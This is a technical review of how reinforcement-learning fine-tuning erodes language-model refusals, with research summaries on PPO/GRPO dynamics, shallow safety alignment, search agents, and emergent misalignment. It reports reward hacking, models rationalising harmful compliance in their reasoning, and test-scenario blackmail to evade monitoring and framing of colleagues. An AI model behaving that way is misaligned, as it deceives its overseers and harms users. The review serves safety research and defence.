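Chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers far more heavily than KL divergence does. An answer that becomes a thousand times as likely contributes 999 to the average that defines chi-squared divergence, but only 6.9, the natural logarithm of a thousand, to the one that defines KL divergence. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, who proved the bound, therefore recommend a chi-squared penalty.

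Their language-model experiment used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. With no penalty, the median true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. It rose to 16.81 with the best KL penalty and to 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty, a difference smaller than the variation among the five KL runs. Both reward models were meant to measure the same quality, so the experiment tested the effect of scoring errors, not the effect of leaving harm out of the reward.

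The bound uses one correlation, ρ, for all prompts and protects only the average true reward. Most requests are harmless, so helpfulness may correlate well with the true reward overall even if the two are opposed on dangerous requests. Training on helpfulness alone can then raise the average while making answers to dangerous requests worse. Developers also can't calculate ρ without some measurements of the true reward.

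Testing the reward on typical answers may not reveal the problem. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model whose outputs are nearly all good, with a true reward of 0. A small fraction are bad, with a true reward of −1, but an automatic judge gives them a positive score. If one output in a thousand is bad and the judge scores bad outputs at 2, the judge's mean squared error on the original model's outputs is only 0.009. After optimisation against the judge's score at β = 0.2, however, about 96% of the model's outputs are bad.

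Experts who check ordinary samples will seldom see the outputs that the judge overrates. In this model, they need far more labels than experts who check samples weighted towards what the optimised policy might produce, and the difference grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. Dandapanthula and colleagues used both kinds of sample to correct the judge, on clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, and only the weighted samples reduced reward hacking.

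### Where PPO departs from the formula

Some of this magnification occurs without training. Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the reference model unchanged, but in the refusal example it returns a compliant answer whenever at least one sample complies, which happens 56% of the time with 16 samples and 96% with 64. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact covariance rule for this method too.

The formula describes an ideal end point for PPO. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO approximates it when training runs close to convergence and the network is flexible enough. Most runs stop earlier, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that stopping at a chosen divergence often has much the same effect as a KL penalty. A run with a small β but few updates may therefore stay much closer to the reference model than the formula predicts.

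PPO also learns only from answers the policy samples. At β = 0.05, an answer that scores one point above all the others should make up 83% of the optimal policy's answers, even if the reference model gives it only once in 100 million samples. But if training samples 100,000 answers to the prompt from a policy close to the reference model, the chance of seeing that answer even once is about 0.1%. Training might still reach it gradually by first making similar answers more likely, but the formula for the optimal policy doesn't show whether it will.

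Theoretical work treats this as a question of coverage. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), coverage means whether the reference model gives high-scoring answers enough probability. Aouad and colleagues face a similar limit when they approximate the tilted policy from 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, because an answer missing from the sample gets no weight.

Limited sampling makes it hard for PPO to find the extremely rare answers in Kwa and colleagues' construction. Limited sampling gives much less protection when the reference model already complies with harmful prompts 5% of the time. A batch with 50 such prompts would then contain at least one compliant answer 92% of the time.

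The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. The formula therefore can't account for side effects such as Helpful-PPO giving fewer unsafe answers after training that included no unsafe requests.

These departures make the formula hard to test against published runs. For example, PPO-H still gave harmless answers to 39% of its main test prompts despite its small β, either because training stopped well short of the optimum or because the reward model scored the safer answers higher on those prompts.

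## How PPO updates wear down refusals

The formula for the optimal policy doesn't show how quickly PPO approaches it. A model that almost never complies with harmful requests gives PPO almost no compliant answers to reinforce, so its refusals can last a long time even if the reward scores them badly. Once compliant answers appear, each update makes them more common in later batches.

### One update on a harmful prompt

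In the earlier example, a policy refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, refusals score 0 and compliant answers score 2, so the average score is 0.1. If the value network predicts this average correctly, a sampled refusal has an advantage of −0.1 and a compliant answer has one of +1.9. The update makes the refusal's tokens slightly less likely and the compliant answer's tokens much more likely.

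The value network may be wrong, though. If it has learned mostly from ordinary requests, it might predict 1.0, which gives every refusal an advantage of −1. PPO then makes refusals less likely even in a batch with no compliant answers. The lost probability goes to the policy's other possible responses, which could be vague replies or changes of subject rather than compliance. If the network predicts too low a score, sampled refusals gain probability instead. These errors cancel out on average, but in a single batch they can make refusals more or less likely.

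GRPO compares answers to the same prompt instead of using such a prediction. If five answers score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2, and only the last complies, the compliant answer gets an advantage of +2 and each refusal gets −0.5. If all five are refusals with equal scores, the prompt has no effect on the update. Real reward models rarely produce exact ties, so GRPO would usually reinforce the highest-scoring refusals. Under a helpfulness-only reward, these may be the ones that provide part of what the user asked for.

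The reward model scores the whole answer, so PPO must divide the credit among its tokens. An accurate value network would give most of the credit to the opening. After "Sure, here are the steps", it should already predict a score near 2, which leaves later tokens with advantages near zero. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) points out that with a poor value network, most tokens in an answer have advantages of the same sign. When that sign is positive, the opening, the instructions and the punctuation all become more likely.

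The clip has no effect on the first gradient step, because the policy hasn't changed yet and every probability ratio is 1. It matters when PPO makes several passes over a batch, and it restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement-learning system for language models, gives an example with ε = 0.2. If a token's probability is 1%, it can rise only to 1.2% before the clip removes the incentive to raise it further. If it is 90%, the limit is 108%, so the clip never stops the increase.

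The clip's lower limit also matters for refusals. Suppose a refusal's first token has a probability of 95% and "Sure" has the other 5%. In one batch, the clip removes the incentive to raise "Sure" above 6%, but a negative advantage can push the refusal token down to 76%. The clip therefore slows the direct reinforcement of rare compliance more than it protects a common refusal. Actual changes may be much smaller if the learning rate is low.

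The KL penalty is zero at the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and it grows slowly. Suppose compliance has risen from 5% to 20%. At β = 0.05, the value used for PPO-H, the penalty lowers the reward for a compliant answer by 0.05 × ln 4 = 0.07 points and raises the reward for a refusal by 0.01. These changes are small compared with the two-point gap between their scores. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO usually puts it in the loss as a separate term. *Echo Chamber* (2025), a study of mathematics training, found that GRPO tolerated a high KL coefficient better than PPO did, probably because of this difference.

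### Why rare answers spread slowly

In the two-answer example, the average change an update makes to the log-odds of complying is proportional to the covariance between reward and harm, 2*p*(1 − *p*). This covariance is 0.095 when the policy complies 5% of the time and 0.002 when it complies 0.1% of the time. If the policy never complies, the covariance is zero and updates don't make compliance more likely, however high it would score.

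*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a general version of this result. If a model's own answers to a prompt all score about the same, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, even if a much better answer exists. The proof covers PPO as well as simpler methods.

With fixed step sizes and no KL penalty, a policy that initially complies 0.1% of the time needs about 41 times as many updates to reach 50% compliance as one that starts at 5%. As refusal training gets stronger, the KL coefficient β below which the policy comes to comply falls only slowly, but the shift to compliance can take so long that training ends first.

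This calculation leaves out updates from other prompts. Learning to answer ordinary requests more readily could also make a model comply with harmful ones, even if no batch contained a harmful answer.

### An experiment with 11 models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) call this protection a safety buffer in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They used GRPO to train 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Yi families. Their three environments were versions of therapy-talk, action-advice and political-questions, the simulated services in which Williams and colleagues trained models on user approval.

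Half of the users in each environment were gameable, meaning they rewarded harmful advice or political agreement. In therapy-talk, the prompt described these users as easily persuaded. In the other two environments, the model had to infer this from how the user wrote, such as a message that seemed to seek validation.

Each run had 300 steps, with two prompts per step and five answers per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied the user would be. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each answer encouraged the harmful behaviour or endorsed the user's politics. Exploitation was the largest gap in this rating between gameable and other users at any point in training, averaged over three runs.

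The reward counted against refusals, although the harm here was bad advice and flattery rather than dangerous instructions. In the two advice environments, the reward model's prompt stated that the user hates responses that refuse to engage. Across about 15,600 answers to gameable users, refusals and cautious phrases correlated with lower rewards in all three environments.

| Environment | Correlation of exploitation with model size | With general capability | With resistance to sycophancy on a standard test |
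|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | −0.84 | −0.63 | +0.31 |
| Action-advice | +0.81 | +0.90 | −0.87 |
| Political-questions | +0.72 | +0.76 | −0.57 |

Larger models were therefore safer in therapy-talk but more exploitative elsewhere. The political-questions result is the least robust, because leaving out one model could reduce the correlation with size to 0.12.

To test whether size or earlier training protected models in therapy-talk, Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two base models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, which had not been through chat training. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation, so size alone doesn't explain the protection. The researchers credit safety training, but chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions and play a role, and the experiment doesn't separate these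 effects.

The larger chat models still earned high rewards in therapy-talk because gameable users also liked some harmless features of an answer, such as questions about their situation. A model that rarely sampled encouragement could improve its score by using these features more.

### Why the danger was hard to predict

Harmful behaviour often didn't show before training. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters started with no exploitation gap in therapy-talk. The 4-billion-parameter model showed no gap for the first half of training, so a shorter run would have made it look safe. Its gap then rose sharply and ended above those of the two smallest models.

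The researchers also generated 100 answers from each untrained model in each environment. The initial gaps did not correlate significantly with size, capability or sycophancy. A sample of 100 can easily miss rare behaviour, since a strategy that appears in 0.5% of answers would be absent from 61% of such samples. A full training run generates 3,000 answers and would probably include that strategy several times.

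Safety benchmarks were little better as predictors. The researchers tried seven, covering jailbreaks, bias and ethics among other topics, and singled out only the sycophancy benchmark as useful, though it was reliable only in the action-advice environment. A discrimination benchmark also had statistically significant correlations in two environments, but with opposite signs.

The opposite results for therapy-talk and action-advice are surprising, because both involve users who are considering something harmful. Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice in three steps to make it more like therapy-talk:

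- Telling the model that it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the positive correlation between size and exploitation.
- Adding explicit descriptions of vulnerable users moved the correlation slightly towards the one in therapy-talk, but the results varied a lot.
- Removing the differences in writing style between gameable and other users brought the correlations close to those in therapy-talk.

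Larger models seem better at responding to clear signs that a user needs care, but also better at noticing from a user's tone that flattery will be rewarded. Strong protection in one setting is therefore weak evidence of protection in another.

To check GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of harm, the three researchers rated 150 answers without knowing which model had written them or how GPT-4.1-mini had scored them. Its ratings agreed with theirs almost as well as theirs agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.786 for the model and 0.807 for a human rater). It underrated harm in action-advice, averaging 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with the researchers' 3.3. This affects the absolute levels more than the comparisons between models. The simulated users are harder to defend, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 often gave quite different scores when asked to predict the same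 users' satisfaction.

### How the optimiser affects the buffer

In each round of KTO, Williams and colleagues collected 160 conversations, each from a different starting situation, and trained on the 10 best-rated and 10 worst-rated. A harmful strategy that the model uses 1% of the time has an 80% chance of appearing at least once in 160 conversations, but only a 5% chance in the five answers GRPO samples for one prompt. If users rate a conversation with that strategy highly, it becomes one of the 10 examples to encourage, while most of the ordinary conversations are left out of training.

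Eshuijs and colleagues overstate the protection GRPO offers when they argue that it is safer because it can reinforce only what a model consistently generates. Like PPO, GRPO trains on many prompts, and when a rare answer outscores the rest of its group, its advantage is large. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes the size of the gap, so scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2. A slightly higher score for compliance can therefore affect the update as much as a much higher one. In PPO, the advantage stays proportional to the gap unless the implementation rescales it.

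The experimental evidence for the buffer comes only from GRPO. The researchers did not run KTO or PPO, and they acknowledge that other on-policy algorithms may behave differently. The theory of vanishing gradients suggests that PPO should have a similar buffer, but errors in PPO's value network could make that buffer less dependable.

Supervised fine-tuning lacks this buffer because the training text comes from outside the model. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on a separate test rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps and to 87.9% after six.

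Attempts to restore or strengthen refusals show the same limit. In *CHASE* (2026), GRPO training against adversarial prompts produced only sporadic refusals, and the researchers needed supervised fine-tuning to make them consistent. They had to write synthetic refusals for prompts the model never refused. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) started with models edited to stop refusing. RLHF did not restore refusals, but supervised fine-tuning on data containing about 0.1% refusals largely did. The two methods used different data and settings, though, so the methods themselves may not explain the difference.

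On-policy training also tends to change a model less in general. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, for the same performance on a new task, reinforcement learning stayed closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning did and preserved more of its earlier abilities. This is less reassuring when the reward favours compliance, because training then directly rewards the loss of refusals.

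### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

Safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and it began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Making the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this to 2.1%, because pretraining had already taught it how such a sentence usually continues.

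The chat model had the opposite weakness. It continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 51.5% of the time when given the first ten. Its token probabilities differed greatly from the base model's over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less afterwards.

RLHF can do little to correct this, because it trains the policy only on its own answers. Once the policy always opens with a refusal, it never samples an answer that starts harmfully and then stops, so training never rewards it for recovering.

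Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical explanation. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first *t* tokens. The gradient of expected harm is then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where the covariance is over the choice of token *t*. If the first token settles whether an answer will be harmful, later tokens can't change $h_t$, so their covariance is zero and training on harm leaves them alone.

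The derivation works for any score of a complete answer, so it should also cover a helpfulness reward, although Young doesn't apply it to one. The part of the reward that separates complying from refusing acts mainly on the opening tokens. Later tokens still affect how useful a compliant answer is, so the same reward can also make the answer's instructions clearer and more complete.

Refusals are easy to lose because training only has to make the model less likely to begin with one. Much of the ability to write a harmful answer survives from pretraining, so training doesn't have to teach it. In the fine-tuning attack by Qi and colleagues, the opening tokens had the largest gradients, and the model's predictions for them changed the most.

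The same concentration suggests a defence. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with a much stronger penalty on changes to the first five tokens. After training, 4.6% of answers were harmful, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised the harmful rate from 1.5% to 23.4% with the ordinary method, but only to 3.2% with the penalty, with almost no loss of summary quality. They tested this on supervised fine-tuning, not PPO, but their loss can be derived from a reinforcement-learning objective with a separate KL coefficient for each position, so a PPO version seems feasible.

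Another approach is to make refusals extend deeper into an answer. The researchers trained the chat model on 256 artificial examples, many of which began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. When the answer was started with five harmful tokens, the rate of harmful completions fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also made refusals extend deeper, by presenting comparisons to DPO in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, its method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

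### Refusal rates during training

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tracked refusals through training and found another case in which an initial test misses a model's vulnerability. They finished pretraining two copies of a partly trained model with a billion parameters, one on ordinary web text and the other on text about harmful situations and safer responses. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often.

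DPO on general helpfulness preferences then reduced the web-text copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0. Under GRPO with a reward only for correct arithmetic, the rates fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Its advantage in retaining refusals nearly disappeared when the safety text made up only about 0.01% of pretraining.

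Tests that developers watch during training can miss weakened refusals. In *C-Instrument* (2026), reinforcement learning reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 22.4% to 12.8%, while failures to refuse unsafe requests rose only slightly, from 2.5% to 3.0%. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, those failures rose from 14.4% to 21.0%. Half of the XSTest prompts have eight words or fewer, so they poorly represent real conversations.

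Reinforcement learning doesn't always lower refusal rates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which safety tasks made up 5% of the training mixture. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Much of this reversed in the next training stage, when refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%.

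### The effect of β and training length

*Safety Instincts* (2025) measured how β affects safety, but with a reward that made models safer. At β = 0.0001, the trained model resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost some of its general ability. At β = 0.01, it resisted 93.6%, so a hundredfold increase in β lowered resistance by only 6.1 percentage points. If the penalty acts similarly when the reward favours compliance, small adjustments to β won't preserve many refusals.

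Shorter or gentler training also helps only partly. When Lu and colleagues cut the DPO learning rate by more than half, both copies of their model lost fewer refusals, but the gap between them remained. None of these experiments varied β or the length of training in a PPO run rewarded only for helpfulness, so there is no measured safe setting for either.

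## Rewards for mathematics, search and code that say nothing about safety

Many language models now learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks their answers and assigns the reward. A mathematics answer gets 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't, and code gets its reward for passing tests. Like helpfulness-only training, RLVR leaves harm out of the reward. However, its training tasks usually contain no harmful requests, so the reward never directly favours a harmful answer over a refusal, and any increase in harm must be a side effect of what the model learns on harmless tasks.

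### A theorem on when safety stays the same

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that RLVR can improve reasoning without making a model less safe. Their analysis sorts the possible answers to a prompt into "paths", or patterns of tokens. It assumes that answers on a path *r* have a fixed probability *g*(*r*) of being correct and a fixed probability *s*(*r*) of being safe. Under the KL-penalised objective, the optimal policy again reweights the reference model's probabilities, this time by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ for each path. The expected share of safe answers then changes by at most

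$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]\big| \;\le\; \frac{\big|\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s, w)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}$$

When the reward is correctness, the covariance rule implies that safety doesn't change if a path's safety is statistically independent of its correctness, because their covariance is then zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward can meet this condition, for example one that is zero for everything outside the target task.

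When independence fails, they prove that the change can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$. At the KL coefficients they used, 0.0001 and 0.001, the optimal policy gives almost only correct answers, so this second bound gives little protection. If the reference model solves a problem with probability *p*, and each path is always right or always wrong, χ² is about 1/*p* − 1. If the model already solves a problem 80% of the time, the bound allows the share of safe answers to move by 50 percentage points. If it solves the problem half the time or less, the bound allows any change.

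No answer to a harmful request earns a reward for correct arithmetic, so the theorem predicts that training with this reward won't change how the model answers harmful requests. But like the general formula for the optimal policy, the theorem leaves out the ways that training on one prompt can change answers to another, and only experiments can show how large those changes are.

### Safety scores after training on mathematics and code

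Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models with their starting models on 1,418 prompts from five safety test sets. After RLVR, the share of answers that an automatic classifier judged harmful fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. A separate harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by a negligible 0.02. In two models trained instead by supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, the share of harmful answers rose by 24.8 points.

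The average combines very different starting models. The table gives the share of harmful answers on the largest test set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% |
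| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Both large falls came from a specialised mathematics model that had given harmful answers to most of the prompts. The "Instruct" models, already trained as chat assistants, all became slightly more harmful on this test. Only the rise in the 32-billion-parameter model is clearly larger than sampling error, and that model's results on the four smaller test sets barely changed overall.

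RLVR also improved that model very little. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 95.5% to 95.6%, and it solved one more of the 30 problems in a harder competition. The two supervised models went from solving 13% of the competition problems to more than half. The comparison therefore doesn't show that RLVR would preserve safety if it improved reasoning as much as supervised fine-tuning did.

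*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found more damage in a broader comparison of released reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. On 1,200 text openings that tend to draw offensive continuations, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for the original models, 31.4% for models trained with GRPO and similar methods, and 41.9% for models given supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. When the models were told to avoid toxic language, the scores were 13.5%, 20.9% and 40.9%. Reinforcement learning raised toxicity less than supervised fine-tuning did, but it caused the largest increase in stereotyping.

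These results are consistent with Lu, Tang and Cavallaro's training run on arithmetic, in which GRPO also weakened refusals. Cho and colleagues' evidence supports the narrower claim that a short RLVR run on mathematics or code can leave refusals nearly intact.

### Search agents that still refuse but search for harmful material

A search agent is a language model that can pause its reasoning to query a search engine, then continue with the results. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained such agents with PPO and GRPO, starting from instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The reward depended on the final answer to a factual question and on the format of the response. None of the training questions were harmful.

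The researchers then gave the agents harmful instructions from four public benchmarks. An automatic judge rated how firmly each agent refused, how safe its whole response was and how safe each search query was. Without special prompting, the trained agents' refusal scores differed from those of the original models by less than one point out of 100. The trained agents usually turned a dangerous request into a harmless query, such as one about the legal consequences of money laundering.

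This protection failed when a simple trigger made the agent search before it could begin a refusal. The trained agents then often sent a series of queries, each seeking a different part of what the harmful request needed. A revised preprint of the study reports maximum drops across all settings of 23.8% in refusal, 31.8% in response safety and 69.6% in query safety. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, reports larger maximum drops of 41.2%, 66.6% and 82.4%, with damage appearing after as few as 50 training steps. The trigger also made the original models less safe, but by a smaller amount.

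This result arises partly because refusals depend on their opening words, which an early search bypasses. But openings that merely sounded cooperative did less damage than openings that started a search. The trained agents also searched for harmful material when the researchers began the response with a refusal and then started a search. Search training had therefore changed what the agents did once they were searching.

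Yang and colleagues attribute this change to the reward. A query that closely follows the user's question usually finds the answer, so training on factual questions rewards such queries. The trained model also follows harmful requests closely, which produces harmful queries. GRPO made the queries less safe than PPO did on average, possibly because GRPO gives every token in a successful answer equal credit.

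Even without the trigger, the trained Llama agent sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it searched the web, although its refusal score stayed high. A test that checks only whether the agent refuses would miss those queries.

### The harmful direction and a penalty based on it

A language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each layer of the network. Yang and colleagues recorded the activations at the point where a search begins. They averaged them over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations:

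$$\hat d = \frac{\bar h_{\mathrm{harmful}} - \bar h_{\mathrm{benign}}}{\big\lVert \bar h_{\mathrm{harmful}} - \bar h_{\mathrm{benign}} \big\rVert}$$

This version worked best for Llama. For Qwen, the researchers got better results by comparing the same harmful requests with and without the trigger.

To check that the direction affects behaviour, they shifted the original models' activations along it while the models wrote queries under the trigger. The queries' safety score rose from 36.1 to 64.5 for Qwen and from 27.6 to 54.5 for Llama, mostly because the models added cautious terms such as "ethical implications". In Qwen, the direction was almost at right angles to a direction that controls refusal, and shifting activations along that one didn't make the queries safer. Refusal and query safety can therefore change separately, which helps to explain how an agent can keep refusing while its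 searches become more dangerous.

During reinforcement learning, the activations moved steadily towards the harmful end. After 200 steps, they projected about 2.5 times as far in that direction as those of the original models. The researchers countered this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$r = r_{\mathrm{task}} - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \hat h \cdot \hat d\,\big)$$

Here $\hat h$ is the activation at the start of a search, scaled to length one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A frozen copy of the original model computes the activation from the agent's text, so the agent can't reduce the penalty by changing its internal representations unless it also writes something different.

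With λ = 16, the penalty restored the original models' level of safety within 200 steps and hardly affected accuracy on factual questions. It increased compute by about 0.3% and needed no harmful training examples. Some of the harmless training queries (9.7% for Qwen and 13.6% for Llama) fell slightly on the harmful side of the direction, so the penalty could act on them. A penalty on a random direction had no effect.

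The penalty doesn't work without a task reward. When the researchers trained an agent on harmful requests alone, using only the penalty, it stopped searching or sent meaningless queries. They also tested the penalty against the same trigger they had used to find the problem, so an attacker who knew about the penalty might still get around it.

### Reasoning that leads a model to comply

Training on reasoning can weaken refusals in another way. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, where they can find an excuse for complying. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave 313 harmful requests to nine reasoning models trained on mathematics, code and similar material. The models they were developed from gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. The reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time, counting even mildly harmful answers.

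In one example, a user asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model wrote that this was a serious crime and that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. It then described how to carry out the theft. Excuses of this kind appeared in the reasoning behind 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

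The models could still recognise harm. When asked to classify the same requests, the three models tested labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. They also hadn't copied their excuses from their training data. Yong and Bach found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user", in the 1,000 examples used to train the s1.1 models.

They also tested whether the excuses changed the model's internal state. They had the model rewrite each sentence in its reasoning that made an excuse until it no longer did, and kept everything before that sentence the same. The original sentences raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed both by 0.2 or less. When the researchers artificially raised perceived harm after an excuse, the model refused more often.

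Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. The s1.1 and DeepSeek-R1-distilled models were trained to imitate other models' reasoning, and the analysis of internal states used s1.1-7B. But two of the nine models, from the UniReason and Nemotron projects, were trained to reason through reinforcement learning alone and produced the same kind of excuse, so imitating another model's text can't be the only cause.

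Adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests to the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1-7B produced a model that refused more than 95% of harmful requests, with no loss in reasoning ability. The model still made an excuse for complying in about 37% of its safe responses, but refused anyway.

### Whether learned cheating spreads

A correctness reward can also be given wrongly, for example when code passes its tests without solving the problem. This is the mis-scoring kind of reward hacking. It usually harms nobody directly, but a model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to lie, commit sabotage or help criminals.

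This spread is an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other, more serious kinds. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without telling the user. Those models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley et al., *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

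Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, found that training a model to cheat could have a similar effect. They fine-tuned models on example conversations in which an assistant cheats at harmless tasks. The models went on to cheat at new tasks, and some also became misaligned in other ways. This was supervised training on text the models hadn't written, so it didn't show what happens when a model discovers cheating through reinforcement learning.

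In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. Because the model rarely found the cheats by itself, the researchers described the cheats either in the prompt or in synthetic documents added to earlier training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned.

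In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests they deliberately made wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt described the available cheats. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

The researchers then measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two office scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system to monitor it. In the other, it could fabricate a legal violation by a colleague to gain more influence. Misalignment scores rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

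A partial replication at the UK AI Security Institute gave weaker results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems that allowed three cheats. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat at most settings. The most misaligned of these models misbehaved in only 4% to 6% of tests on average. Models that learned about the cheats from documents reached 13%, and combining both methods reached 15%.

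One scenario accounted for most of the higher averages. In the worst run, the model framed a colleague 71% of the time but behaved badly only a few per cent of the time in most other tests. Golechha and colleagues also used a stricter judge than MacDiarmid and colleagues, because the original had counted gibberish and confused answers as misaligned. This lowers the rates and makes them harder to compare with Anthropic's.

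Another experiment in 2026 used reinforcement learning alone, with no documents or hints, to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of coding tasks that could be cheated in different ways. Both models found cheats by themselves and began to cheat more often on unfamiliar tasks, especially other coding tasks. However, they scored close to zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests, except in the monitoring scenario, which Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before training too.

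| Experiment | Models | Training | How the models learned of the cheats | Spread to other misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Several | Supervised fine-tuning | From the training examples | In some models |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's | Reinforcement learning on production coding tasks | Prompt or documents | Broad and consistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | GRPO on problems with wrong tests | Prompt, plus documents in some runs | Clear |
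| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | A variant of GRPO on programming problems | Prompt, documents or both | Inconsistent |
| Experiment without hints (2026) | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B | Reinforcement learning on varied coding tasks | By exploring | Almost none |

### Inoculation prompting

If cheating spreads because the model treats it as a sign of bad character, describing it as acceptable should stop the spread. Inoculation prompting applies this idea by telling the model in the training prompt that the unwanted behaviour is allowed. Developers remove this statement when they use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation prompting the most reliable of the remedies they tested, which also included preventing the cheating and adding varied safety training.

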